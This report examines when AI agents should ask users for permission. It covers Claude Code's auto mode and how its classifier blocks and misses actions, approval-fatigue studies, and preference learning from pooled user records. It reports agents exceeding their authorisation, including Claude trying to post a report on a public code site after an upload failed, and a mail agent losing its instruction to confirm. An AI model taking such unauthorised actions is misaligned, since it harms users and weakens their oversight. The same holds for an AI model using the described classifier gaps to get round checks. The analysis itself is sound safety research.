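| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

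None of these reasons is that the agent was about to do something dangerous, though some safety objections may be among the corrections or the 32% of interruptions the list leaves out. As with takeovers from a web agent, a maker that treated every interruption as an objection to what the agent was doing would be wrong much of the time.

What the user does next could help separate the reasons for an interruption. A user who says "Put those back" gives evidence about permission, while one who says "the invoices are in the other folder" is telling the agent where to look. If the user does nothing after interrupting, the interruption is hard to classify, so it is safest to leave it out of the estimate of p, the chance that a user would object.

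### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In March 2026, users were approving 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August, they were approving 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so the share refused had fallen from 7% to 3%. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work. The figures don't show whether Claude Code was asking to do fewer bad things or users were reading the prompts less carefully.

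Most commands that a coding agent runs are routine, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic takes the contrast with plans as a sign that people scrutinise some questions more than others. A plan also concerns something most users have a view on. In its research on Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it, and permission prompts are usually about how to build it.

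A rejected plan wasn't necessarily unsafe, since the user may only want one step changed. Even so, asking about a plan may be better than asking about each action. A mail agent that proposes to delete everything more than a year old, except letters from the landlord, gives its user one decision to make. If it asks about 200 messages one at a time, the user is likely to stop reading well before the end.

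The 97% also leaves out people who had stopped answering prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Those sessions add few approvals or refusals to the record, though their users may have strong views about what an agent should do.

An agent can strongly influence even a considered answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, at most about half of the choices would have matched. In the February study, 35% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it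 did so to offer a choice between approaches. A maker that learned from those choices in escalation records would partly be learning its own agent's recommendations.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

To find out how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

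The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that a person had approved. People refused only six that auto mode had allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Adding human review to auto mode would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also became less vigilant as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is approval fatigue, and by the condition rpL > c it raises the loss L at which a prompt becomes worthwhile. Take the deletion of old mail that 3% of users would object to, with a prompt that takes 15 seconds:

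| Share of unwanted actions users catch (r) | Smallest loss that justifies a prompt |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 8 minutes |
| 13.6% | about 1 hour |
| 5% | about 2 hours 47 minutes |

A reflexive click takes less than 15 seconds, which lowers these figures somewhat. But each extra prompt makes the user less likely to catch the next mistake, and the condition leaves out that effect.

Two weaknesses in the test probably made people look worse than they are. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. Someone looking after a company's live database would presumably read more carefully. The testers also had no way to know what a stranger's project normally required. Neither weakness is likely to explain the whole gap, since people would have to be about six and a half times as vigilant to match auto mode.

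A third limit is that the tester study doesn't report how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. Without that rate, auto mode's 89% score means little, since a check that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. In March, Anthropic had measured the rate at 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its own employees, but those were different actions and an earlier version of the check.

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the check still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. The company paid for the tester study, designed the check that did well in it, and has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping.

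### What practitioners say about their own approvals

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on approval fatigue. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request again. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

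Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not by itself count as evidence that a person wants the same decision made automatically in future. This is a direct objection to learning a rule from approvals, including a user's own. Partial pooling would make this problem worse if the later approvals were the careless ones. After 200 approvals from one user, an agent would be very confident about that user, mostly because of clicks made after the user had stopped reading.

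The study also suggests that some approvals are more informative than others. Among the survey respondents, 76.6% said they more carefully checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests. A maker could give an approval more weight if it came early in a session, took the user several seconds and concerned a kind of action that users tend to check carefully. None of these studies tested such a weighting, and a long pause before a click may only mean that the user was away.

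Refusals are also concentrated in particular kinds of action. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents were less willing to allow deleting files than other actions, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. Routine commands greatly outnumber deletions, so we can't tell from a 3% refusal rate across all prompts how many users would always refuse a deletion.

The respondents were recruited through professional contacts and social media, so they may hold stronger opinions than most people. They were also reporting their own behaviour and may have described it too favourably. 70.1% said they generally paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the testers stopping about one dangerous command in seven, though the testers were a different group of people.

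The scope of a refusal can be as unclear as the scope of an approval. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the earlier refusals. Similarly, if a user refuses to let a mail agent delete 200 messages, the agent might move them to a folder that empties itself after 30 days. The log would show one refusal and one action the user didn't object to. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let people say whether they are ruling out one action or the whole approach.

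Claude Code has one prompt where users say directly what the agent may do in future. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, when the agent first tries to read a file outside the project in auto mode, the user can keep allowing such reads, block them from now on, or refuse this one and decide again next time. Those answers would be much easier to learn from than a plain "allow", as long as the prompt stayed rare enough that people read it.

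### What a rule fitted to approvals would learn

Suppose a maker trains a rule on 10,000 permission prompts, of which 50 were for dangerous commands. That number is made up. If users refuse 3% of all prompts and 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the record looks like this:

| Command | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 43 | 7 | 50 |
| Harmless | 9,657 | 293 | 9,950 |
| All | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

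A rule that allows everything matches the users' decisions 9,700 times, for an accuracy of 97.0%. An ideal safety rule would block exactly the 50 dangerous commands. It would match the users' decisions on the seven dangerous commands they refused and the 9,657 harmless ones they approved, a total of 9,664, or 96.6%. The ideal rule therefore predicts approvals less accurately than the rule that allows everything.

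Neither more records nor a better model would help. The extra records would contain the same mistakes in the same proportions, and a model that could recognise every dangerous command would learn that users approve 86% of them, so it would predict approval. The same problem arose with over-shared data, where a predictor that copied people's choices also copied their errors.

A maker that estimated L separately could still use the record. In this example users refuse 14% of dangerous commands and about 3% of harmless ones, so a refusal is nearly five times as likely when the command is dangerous. At p = 14%, the condition pL > c favours asking whenever an unwanted action is more than about seven times as bad as a prompt, and a dangerous command is surely worse than that. But if asked, the user would approve the command about six times in seven, so to prevent the harm the agent has to do something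 other than ask the same question again.

### The rule Anthropic adopted

Auto mode uses a second AI model, the classifier, to review the agent's actions in place of the user. In the version that Anthropic described in March, the agent could read and search files without review. It could also edit files inside the project without review, because version control, which keeps earlier copies of code, made those edits easy to inspect. The classifier reviewed everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the project. It received the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations could not lead it to a bad decision.

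The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The March version had more than 20 block rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data elsewhere, switching off logging and changing shared resources. The list has grown since. By default, auto mode blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but lets it delete the exact jobs it created in the same session. A similar rule for a mail agent would let it discard a draft it had just written, but stop it from permanently deleting 200 old messages.

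In pL > c, these rules mostly concern L, and the evidence about p comes from the user's own words rather than from a pooled rate. Anthropic's configuration guide says that a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but that a request to force-push a particular branch does. By the same reasoning, asking for a tidier inbox wouldn't authorise deleting old mail. A few rules, such as the built-in one against sending data outside, hold even if the user asks for the action.

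Claude Code can also draft settings for an individual user, based on the project's files and the names of commands and destinations from the agent's recent sessions in that project. It does not use other people's records for this. The draft mainly lists places the user's organisation trusts, which records pooled from many users would be unlikely to contain.

Anthropic did use some refusals to test the classifier. It collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised and an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated something the user had said or done earlier, such as approving a similar action, as consent. A rule fitted to approvals would make the same mistake on a larger scale. Anthropic had also tuned part of the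 classifier on these 52 cases, so it may miss a larger share of new cases.

Reducing needless blocks made the classifier miss more of the actions it should have stopped. It works in two stages, a quick first pass that blocks when in doubt and a slower second look at whatever the first pass flagged. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second look cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic says the result is an improvement for people who had turned off permission checks but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

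### When Claude Code goes back to asking

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user directly. In one case inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to permission prompts. These limits are the same for every user. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode on again. The user is more likely to read this prompt than one of many in an afternoon, because it is the first in a while and the task has clearly run into trouble. If no one is there to answer, as in a scheduled job, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest.

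It is practical to ask this rarely because few actions are irreversible. In the February study, Claude classified almost a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's API and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the classified actions were software engineering, and the irreversible share would be much higher for an agent that mostly handled correspondence.

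Users can see what the classifier blocked and choose to retry it. Retrying takes some effort, so it is a better label than a click on a prompt that is in the way. As with shared data, though, users will notice a needless block more readily than a harmful action that went ahead. To count those harmful actions, Anthropic would need people to review a random sample of allowed actions, much as Chrome shows some full prompts at random.

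An instruction the user gives in conversation, such as "don't push", also counts as a reason to block, and it applies until the user lifts it. The classifier doesn't store the instruction but rereads the conversation each time, so Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when the agent condenses a long conversation. Summer Yue's mail agent lost its instruction to confirm in this way. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a permanent rule.

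### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's only comparison of harm in real use covers sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity scores of 7 out of 10 or more include deleting rows from a live database. In this range, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

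Those are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so auto mode could have the lower share and still have a higher rate of serious harm overall. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 1,000 manual sessions and 300 of 1,000 auto mode sessions, about six of the manual sessions and seven of the auto mode sessions would involve serious harm. Auto mode would have the higher overall rate if its sessions were more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. Anthropic's article doesn't give the flagging rates.

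Users also chose which mode to work in. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have involved more live databases that could be damaged. The comparison also leaves out people who decline to share their data, and they may work on even more sensitive projects. Together with the tester study, the comparison makes a fair case that auto mode is safer than prompts that people approve out of habit, but it is weak evidence on how auto mode compares with careful review. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems.

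### From coding to other Claude apps

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, except for people who had already chosen another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. By December, recent releases of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode whatever the user's plan, according to a newer version of *Choose a permission mode*.

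The published safety figures cover only Claude Code. Anthropic says it used what it learned from testing there to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but mistakes are easier to detect and undo in coding than in other work. A developer can run the code to see if it works and restore an earlier version if it doesn't, while a user has no similar way to test an email for tact and can't take it back once the agent has sent it.

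The boundary of the user's environment is also harder to draw for a mail agent. A coding agent can trust the project folder and the places it was set up to send code, and treat everything else as outside, but almost every email goes to someone outside the user's own account. If a mail agent blocked every message to an outsider, it could hardly work, and if it trusted everyone in the address book, it could send a payslip to the landlord. The maker would have to decide which recipients and contents the agent should ask about, and people are likely to disagree about that far more than about whether to wipe a live database.

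## Learning one rule from people who disagree

Anthropic built auto mode's rules around harms that nearly everyone wants to avoid. The maker of a mail agent also has to set defaults for actions that people want handled differently. A default learned from users' pooled records can favour the majority even when the minority has far more to lose.

### A vote against a total cost

Suppose a mail agent has a hundred users and is about to delete large attachments from old messages. Ninety users are happy for it to go ahead, and a needless prompt would leave each of them 1 unit worse off. The other ten keep contracts in their mail, and each would be 50 units worse off if the agent deleted the attachments without asking than if it asked first. A majority vote would favor deleting, ninety to ten. But asking would leave the ninety worse off by 90 units in total, while deleting without asking would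 leave the ten worse off by 500, so the agent should ask.

The condition pL > c gives the same answer as comparing total losses, provided that L is the loss among users who object. One user in ten objects and loses 50, so pL is 5, while c is 1. A maker could go wrong by asking all hundred users how much they would lose from a deletion and using the average as L. If the ninety who don't object say 1 and the ten who do say 50, the average is 5.9, pL is 0.59, and the agent goes ahead without asking. The users who object also lose the most, so the maker has to multiply each user's probability of objecting by that user's loss before averaging.

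*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar case, in which an imaginary college-admissions chatbot learns from its users' choices whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so it learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while low-income students miss information they rely on to work out how to afford college.

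### What standard preference learning computes

The chatbot's preference model receives each answer and whether people preferred it, but not the student's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but isn't in the model's input. In an anonymous escalation record, the most important hidden context is who made each choice. The user's reason for stopping the agent is also hidden.

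Standard preference learning gives each option a single score, u. It applies the earlier formula for halts to pairs of options, so that people choose option a over option b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

and finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, these scores rank the options by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the options.

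The proof uses the fact that when no small change to the scores would improve the fit, each option's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its recorded win rates. Raising an option's score raises all its predicted win rates, so the option with the highest recorded total must also have the highest score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

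With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote. In the attachments example, 10% of users prefer to be asked, so the fitted score for asking is about 2.2 below the score for acting (ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2). The gap would be the same if those users each stood to lose 2 units instead of 50.

With three options, the winner can differ from both the majority's choice and the option with the highest average value. The table applies numbers from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof to a mail agent with 100 users. Sixty users value deleting old mail at 10, and the other 40 value it at 0. Ninety users, including all of those 60, value moving it to a folder at 3, and the other ten value it at 1. Everyone values leaving it alone at 2.

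| Option | Average value | Preferred to deleting | Preferred to the folder | Preferred to leaving | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 6.0 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Move to a folder | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| Leave alone | 2.0 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

(The Borda count here includes each option's tie with itself, which counts as one half.)

Deleting has the highest average value and beats each of the others by majority vote, yet preference learning would rank the folder first. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over options that divide them. The ranking also depends on which options are on the list, which makes it less useful as a form of caution in an agent than it might seem. If the agent offered two more folders that everyone liked as much as the first, deleting would score 0.58 and each folder 0.56,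 so deleting would come first even though nobody had changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe the same weakness when a chatbot's training data contain many near-copies of one answer.

Preference learning ranks options by their average value if hidden context makes each option's value vary independently and with the same distribution. This condition is unlikely to hold for an agent's actions, since people probably disagree far more about how harmful a permanent deletion is than about how harmful it is to archive a newsletter.

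No algorithm can solve the problem in general. Suppose leaving the mail alone is worth 0, and deleting it is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In a second population, deleting is worth 1 to half the users and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Half the users choose to delete in both populations, so the records are identical however long the maker collects them, and any algorithm will get one of the two populations wrong.

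People can also sometimes gain under a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. An ordinary user has little reason to halt an agent to change the default for strangers, but a business might have one. For example, a shop that wanted agents to buy from it without asking could run accounts that approved every purchase.

### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance that people choose a over b is

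Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. When people disagree about an option, the model can fit their choices by raising σ, which brings the predicted split closer to even. A second version spreads probability over ten fixed values.

The method also measures how much hidden context matters overall. The measure, r², is the variance of the options' means divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within options. An r² of 1 means that the options explain all the variation in value.

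The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers, some judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard, so that a model couldn't infer the standard from the question. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower value on the combined data revealed the hidden context, even though the model wasn't given the standard used for each comparison.

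They then used the ranges to make more cautious choices. The test had 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. The ten-value version preferred it in 32.1% when it ranked answers by their average and in 13.4% when it ranked them by the bottom 1% of their range, so the gain in safety came from using the range cautiously. The ten-value version was slightly less accurate than the standard model at judging helpfulness, at 66.2% against 68.2%.

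An agent could use a similar rule to protect a minority. In the attachments example, at the 5th percentile of users, acting has a loss of 50 and asking has a loss of 1, so the agent asks. At the 20th percentile, acting has no loss, so the agent acts. The maker's choice of percentile therefore determines how small a minority can make the agent ask everyone. At the 1st percentile, which the chatbot test used, the agent would ask before doing almost anything that more than one user in a hundred strongly objected to.

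This method can't recover the 50 units from choices alone either. It also can't always tell disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. If users stop 10% of deletions, one user in ten may always object, or every user may object to one deletion in ten. In the first case, the agent could ask each user once and remember the answer. In the second, it would have to learn which deletions people mind. The maker needs several decisions from each user to tell these cases apart.

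### What one answer per person leaves out

Later work has measured how much a single answer per person can cost. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe standard preference learning as fitting a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. They compare the best average utility available with the average utility that a method achieves, and call the worst possible ratio the method's distortion. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

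(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

where utilities run from 0 to 1 and β measures how closely choices follow them. At β = 5, someone with the strongest possible preference chooses the better option 99% of the time, and the minimum distortion is about 2.5. In the worst population, then, even the best method achieves only about 40% of the available utility. For large β, the distortion of standard preference learning is at least about twice the minimum. These are worst cases, and a real population may fare much better.

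The loss arises because a choice can't distinguish a strong preference from a much stronger one. Under the earlier formula for halts, someone with βv = 3 halts the agent 95% of the time. Someone with a preference ten times as strong can halt it at most five percentage points more often, so a single halt from either person looks much the same.

Repeated choices reveal more than single ones. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculated how many times each person must compare the same two options on the same task. Let Δ be the smallest difference in average utility between any two options. If a maker estimates each person's preference and averages the results, the number of repeats needed grows at least as fast as 1/Δ². With methods that correct for bias in those estimates, it grows only with log(1/Δ), the slowest rate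 any method can achieve. When Δ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the number of repeats grows about a hundredfold with simple averaging but roughly doubles with bias correction.

Some of the best-known preference data contain few repeat choices per person. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. An agent's log could contain many more per person, but the calculation assumes that each repeat is an independent choice. Someone who clicks "Allow" for the fortieth time may be acting out of habit, and the method would treat this as a very strong preference.

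Halpern and colleagues also review alternatives to fitting a single set of scores, such as fitting several models that each represent part of the population and picking among them at random. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, a 2025 paper on population-proportional alignment, likewise looks for an alternative to Borda-style ranking. Random choice can keep a chatbot's answers varied, but an agent needs to find out which users object so that it asks the right ones. If the attachment agent asked a random 10% of its users, on average it would miss nine of the ten who object, and the expected loss would be 459 units, compared with 90 for asking everyone.

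### Counting events or counting people

Some users contribute far more to a record than others. Suppose ten people watch their mail agent closely, and each sees 200 proposed deletions and stops 30% of them, for 600 stops in total. Another 90 people see ten deletions each and stop 2% overall, for 18 stops. Together, users stopped 618 of 2,900 deletions, or 21%. But if the maker averages the users' individual rates, so that each person counts equally, the result is 4.8%. If the agent has to ask whenever the rate is above 5%, it will ask everyone under the first method but delete without asking under the second.

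The ten frequent interrupters made 97% of the stops. A third possible measure, the share of users who ever stopped a deletion, could be as high as 28%, and it would keep rising as people used the agent longer. A maker therefore has to say which rate it means when it reports that "users stopped" an action.

Real records also contain more decisions from some users than from others. The experts in Agarwal and Hall's phone study were about 1% of users but made at least 7% of all decisions. Heavy users can also lower an overall rate. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically in more of their sessions, so counting events would give their permissive settings extra weight.

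The average across people is the better guide for a new user's default, because a newcomer could be any kind of user. Heavy users soon build up their own records and depend less on the default. But a simple average gives someone who saw one deletion as much weight as someone who saw 200, even though the first person's rate can only be 0% or 100%.

Users also differ in how carefully they answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives each user an attentiveness score η between 0 and 1, and models the chance of a given answer as 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is a fully attentive user's chance of giving it. At η = 0, the user picks between two answers at random. But careless users click "Allow" on permission prompts, so an agent's maker could instead model the chance of a refusal as η times a fully attentive user's chance of refusing. The score would then play the same role as r, the share of unwanted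 actions a user catches, with a separate value for each user.

### How much weight a user's own record deserves

One common way to do partial pooling is to describe the starting belief as a Beta(a, b) distribution, which acts like a record of a earlier stops and b earlier approvals. After the user has stopped k of n actions, the estimate is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

In the earlier example, an agent treated a pooled rate of 3% as equivalent to either 100 observations or ten. The first is a strong prior, Beta(3, 97), and the second a weak one, Beta(0.3, 9.7). For a user who has stopped two of the first four deletions, the estimated rate is 5/104, or 4.8%, under the strong prior and 2.3/14, or 16.4%, under the weak one.

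The right strength depends on how much users differ. If m is the average rate and s = a + b is the strength, the variance between users' underlying rates is m(1 − m)/(s + 1). The table shows what three strengths imply when m is 3%.

| Prior | Standard deviation between users | Weight on the user's own four decisions | Estimate after two stops in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 97) | 1.7 points | 4% | 4.8% |
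| Beta(0.3, 9.7) | 5.1 points | 29% | 16.4% |
| Beta(0.03, 0.97) | 12.1 points | 80% | 40.6% |

Suppose a user stops two of four deletions. If everyone stops close to 3% of deletions, those two stops are probably chance, and the agent should mostly keep to the population's rate. If a few people stop nearly every deletion and the rest stop none, the user is probably one of those few. In the extreme case, where 3% of people always object and the others never do, one answer shows which group the user is in.

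A maker can estimate the strength s from its records, but it first has to subtract the variation due to chance. Suppose each earlier user saw 20 deletions. Even if they all had the same underlying rate of 3%, their recorded rates would have a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. A recorded standard deviation of 4.2 points would imply that s is about 100, and 6.3 points would imply that it is about 10. If each user had seen only one deletion, the standard deviation would be the same for any s, so the maker could not estimate s.

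How much one refusal changes the agent's behaviour should also depend on the kind of action. People may differ little in how often they stop the agent from archiving something but a great deal in how often they stop a payment, so one refused payment should change the agent's behaviour more than one refusal to archive. A language model could make this adjustment without an explicit formula. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's preferences from a few examples.

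Partial pooling can only protect a minority once its members have had a chance to object. If the attachment agent acts by default, it learns who the ten objectors are by costing them 500 units. If it asks all hundred users once and follows their answers, the ninety lose 90 units in total and needn't see the prompt again. An agent should therefore be readier to ask the first time than pL > c suggests, because the answer also improves later decisions. This argument is strongest for actions that come up often and on which each person's view is stable. (Users also differ in how much risk they accept, which changes the threshold rather than p.)

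### A language model's guess against population data

Arcanjo and colleagues tested both parts of such a starting belief, the typical preference and how much people vary around it, by comparing a language model's guess about a new user with a hierarchical Bayes model. The hierarchical model estimates the average and spread of several preferences at once, as the Beta prior does for a single rate.

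Each of the study's seven datasets has between 384 and 1,304 people, 100 of whom the researchers set aside for testing. The language model, Qwen3-32B, read a short profile of each person before estimating their trade-offs. For credit cards, where the data had no usable prices, it rated features from −100 to +100 instead.

The table shows how accurately each method predicted a person's choices before it was given any of them. The last two columns give the number of other people a hierarchical model had to learn from before it overtook the language model.

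| Dataset | No information | Language model's guess | Fitted to all other users | Guess's worth, penalising confident mistakes | Guess's worth, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 10 users | 6 users |
| London trips | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% | 18 | under 6 |
| US cars | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% | 7 | under 2 |
| Chinese cars | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 6 | 3 |
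| Electric cars | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 18 | under 3 |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% | 38 | 65 |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 12 | 4 |

The language model's guess did better than no information on every dataset, but trailed the model fitted to other users by 6 to 16 percentage points. The figure of 65 for beer is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19 to 432. Personal profiles helped on some datasets, especially London trips, but the language model was more accurate without them for US cars, electric cars and credit cards. Most of the guess's value came from general information about what people tend to want.

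The researchers also swapped the spreads of the two starting beliefs. This barely affected the first prediction, but it changed how fast the method learned. After 11 credit-card choices, predictions that started from the language model's guess were 70.9% accurate with a fixed, uniform spread and 77.5% accurate with the population's spread, close to the full hierarchical model's 77.9%. Data on how people differ therefore remained useful after the average had stopped mattering much.

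Language models are poor at supplying that spread. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked for a plausible range for each trade-off, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the method learned as quickly as it did with the fixed spread. Asking eight times and using the variation between the answers also gave far too narrow a range.

The finding about spread probably applies to permissions better than the exact numbers do. Until the maker has records from real users, a language model's first guess about a new tool should count for as much as perhaps ten decisions rather than a hundred.

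The exchange rates may not carry over to an agent's actions, because the datasets record choices among two to four everyday options, and only the London trips were real-life choices. Objections to an agent's actions can be much rarer than those choices. If 3% of users object to a deletion and 40 users each decide on one, there is about a 30% chance that none of them objects. A reasonable guess about rare objections could therefore stay useful well beyond the first 40 users.

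### An average profile against two personal ratings

Judging whether a comment is hateful is closer to a permission decision than choosing a beer is, since people must accept or reject something that others see differently. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) compared filters based on an average profile with ones based on personal profiles. The study used 100 people from a large set of hate-speech ratings, each of whom had rated 10 to 25 comments. A profile contained thresholds for qualities such as insult, violence and disrespect.

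The average profile had an F1 score of 61.8%, averaged over hateful and neutral comments. A single language model with the person's own profile scored 74.5%, and a system of several specialised models scored 81.5%. In a separate test, Gajewska and colleagues built profiles from only a person's first few ratings, and both personal filters beat the average profile after two ratings.

Those early profiles were still partly based on other people, however. Each new profile starts from the population's median, and a rating can move a threshold about 30% of the way towards the severity of the comment. About half of the starting value remains after two such moves, and about 3% after ten. The result therefore supports partial pooling rather than ignoring other people. The system fixes the speed of learning in advance, whereas the Beta method would set it from how much people disagree.

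The study probably overstates how poorly an average profile works for most people. The researchers drew similar numbers of people from five groups, ranging from very strict raters to very lenient ones, so people far from the average were a large part of the test. The average profile was also a weak baseline. The researchers cite BERTweet, a non-personal classifier that scored 80.5% on the same dataset in another team's tests, though those tests may not have used the same people's ratings.

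The best system caught 750 of the 752 comments that people considered hateful, but it also hid 311 of the 950 they considered neutral, about a third. An agent with the same error rates would ask before almost every unwanted action, but also before about a third of the wanted ones. That could be acceptable for rare, serious actions, but with routine ones, users would soon start approving the prompts without reading them.

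Early feedback is also harder to collect for an agent than for a comment filter. Someone can rate two unpleasant comments in a minute without losing anything, and the filter can use those ratings on the next comment. A mail agent might propose a permanent deletion only twice a year. If it doesn't ask the first time, the user's first feedback may come after the messages are gone.

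## Rules that users set for themselves, and differences in risk tolerance

Instead of waiting for a first mistake, a user could tell the agent on the first day to ask before deleting anything. That rule needs no records from other people. In August 2026, Ting Yan tested how well such rules work for people outside the software industry, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

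### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan recruited US adults through UserTesting, a site that pays people to try out products, and analysed results from 113 of them. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of sorting the inbox, getting to the airport and wrapping up travel plans. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

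Each participant worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Approving every action (34 people).** The assistant did nothing until the user allowed it.
- **A shared automatic decision (44 people).** Before the study, a language model decided once for each action whether the assistant could go ahead, and those decisions applied to everyone. The model let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach.
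- **Standing rules (35 people).** Users first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

| | Approving every action | Shared automatic decision | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
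| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

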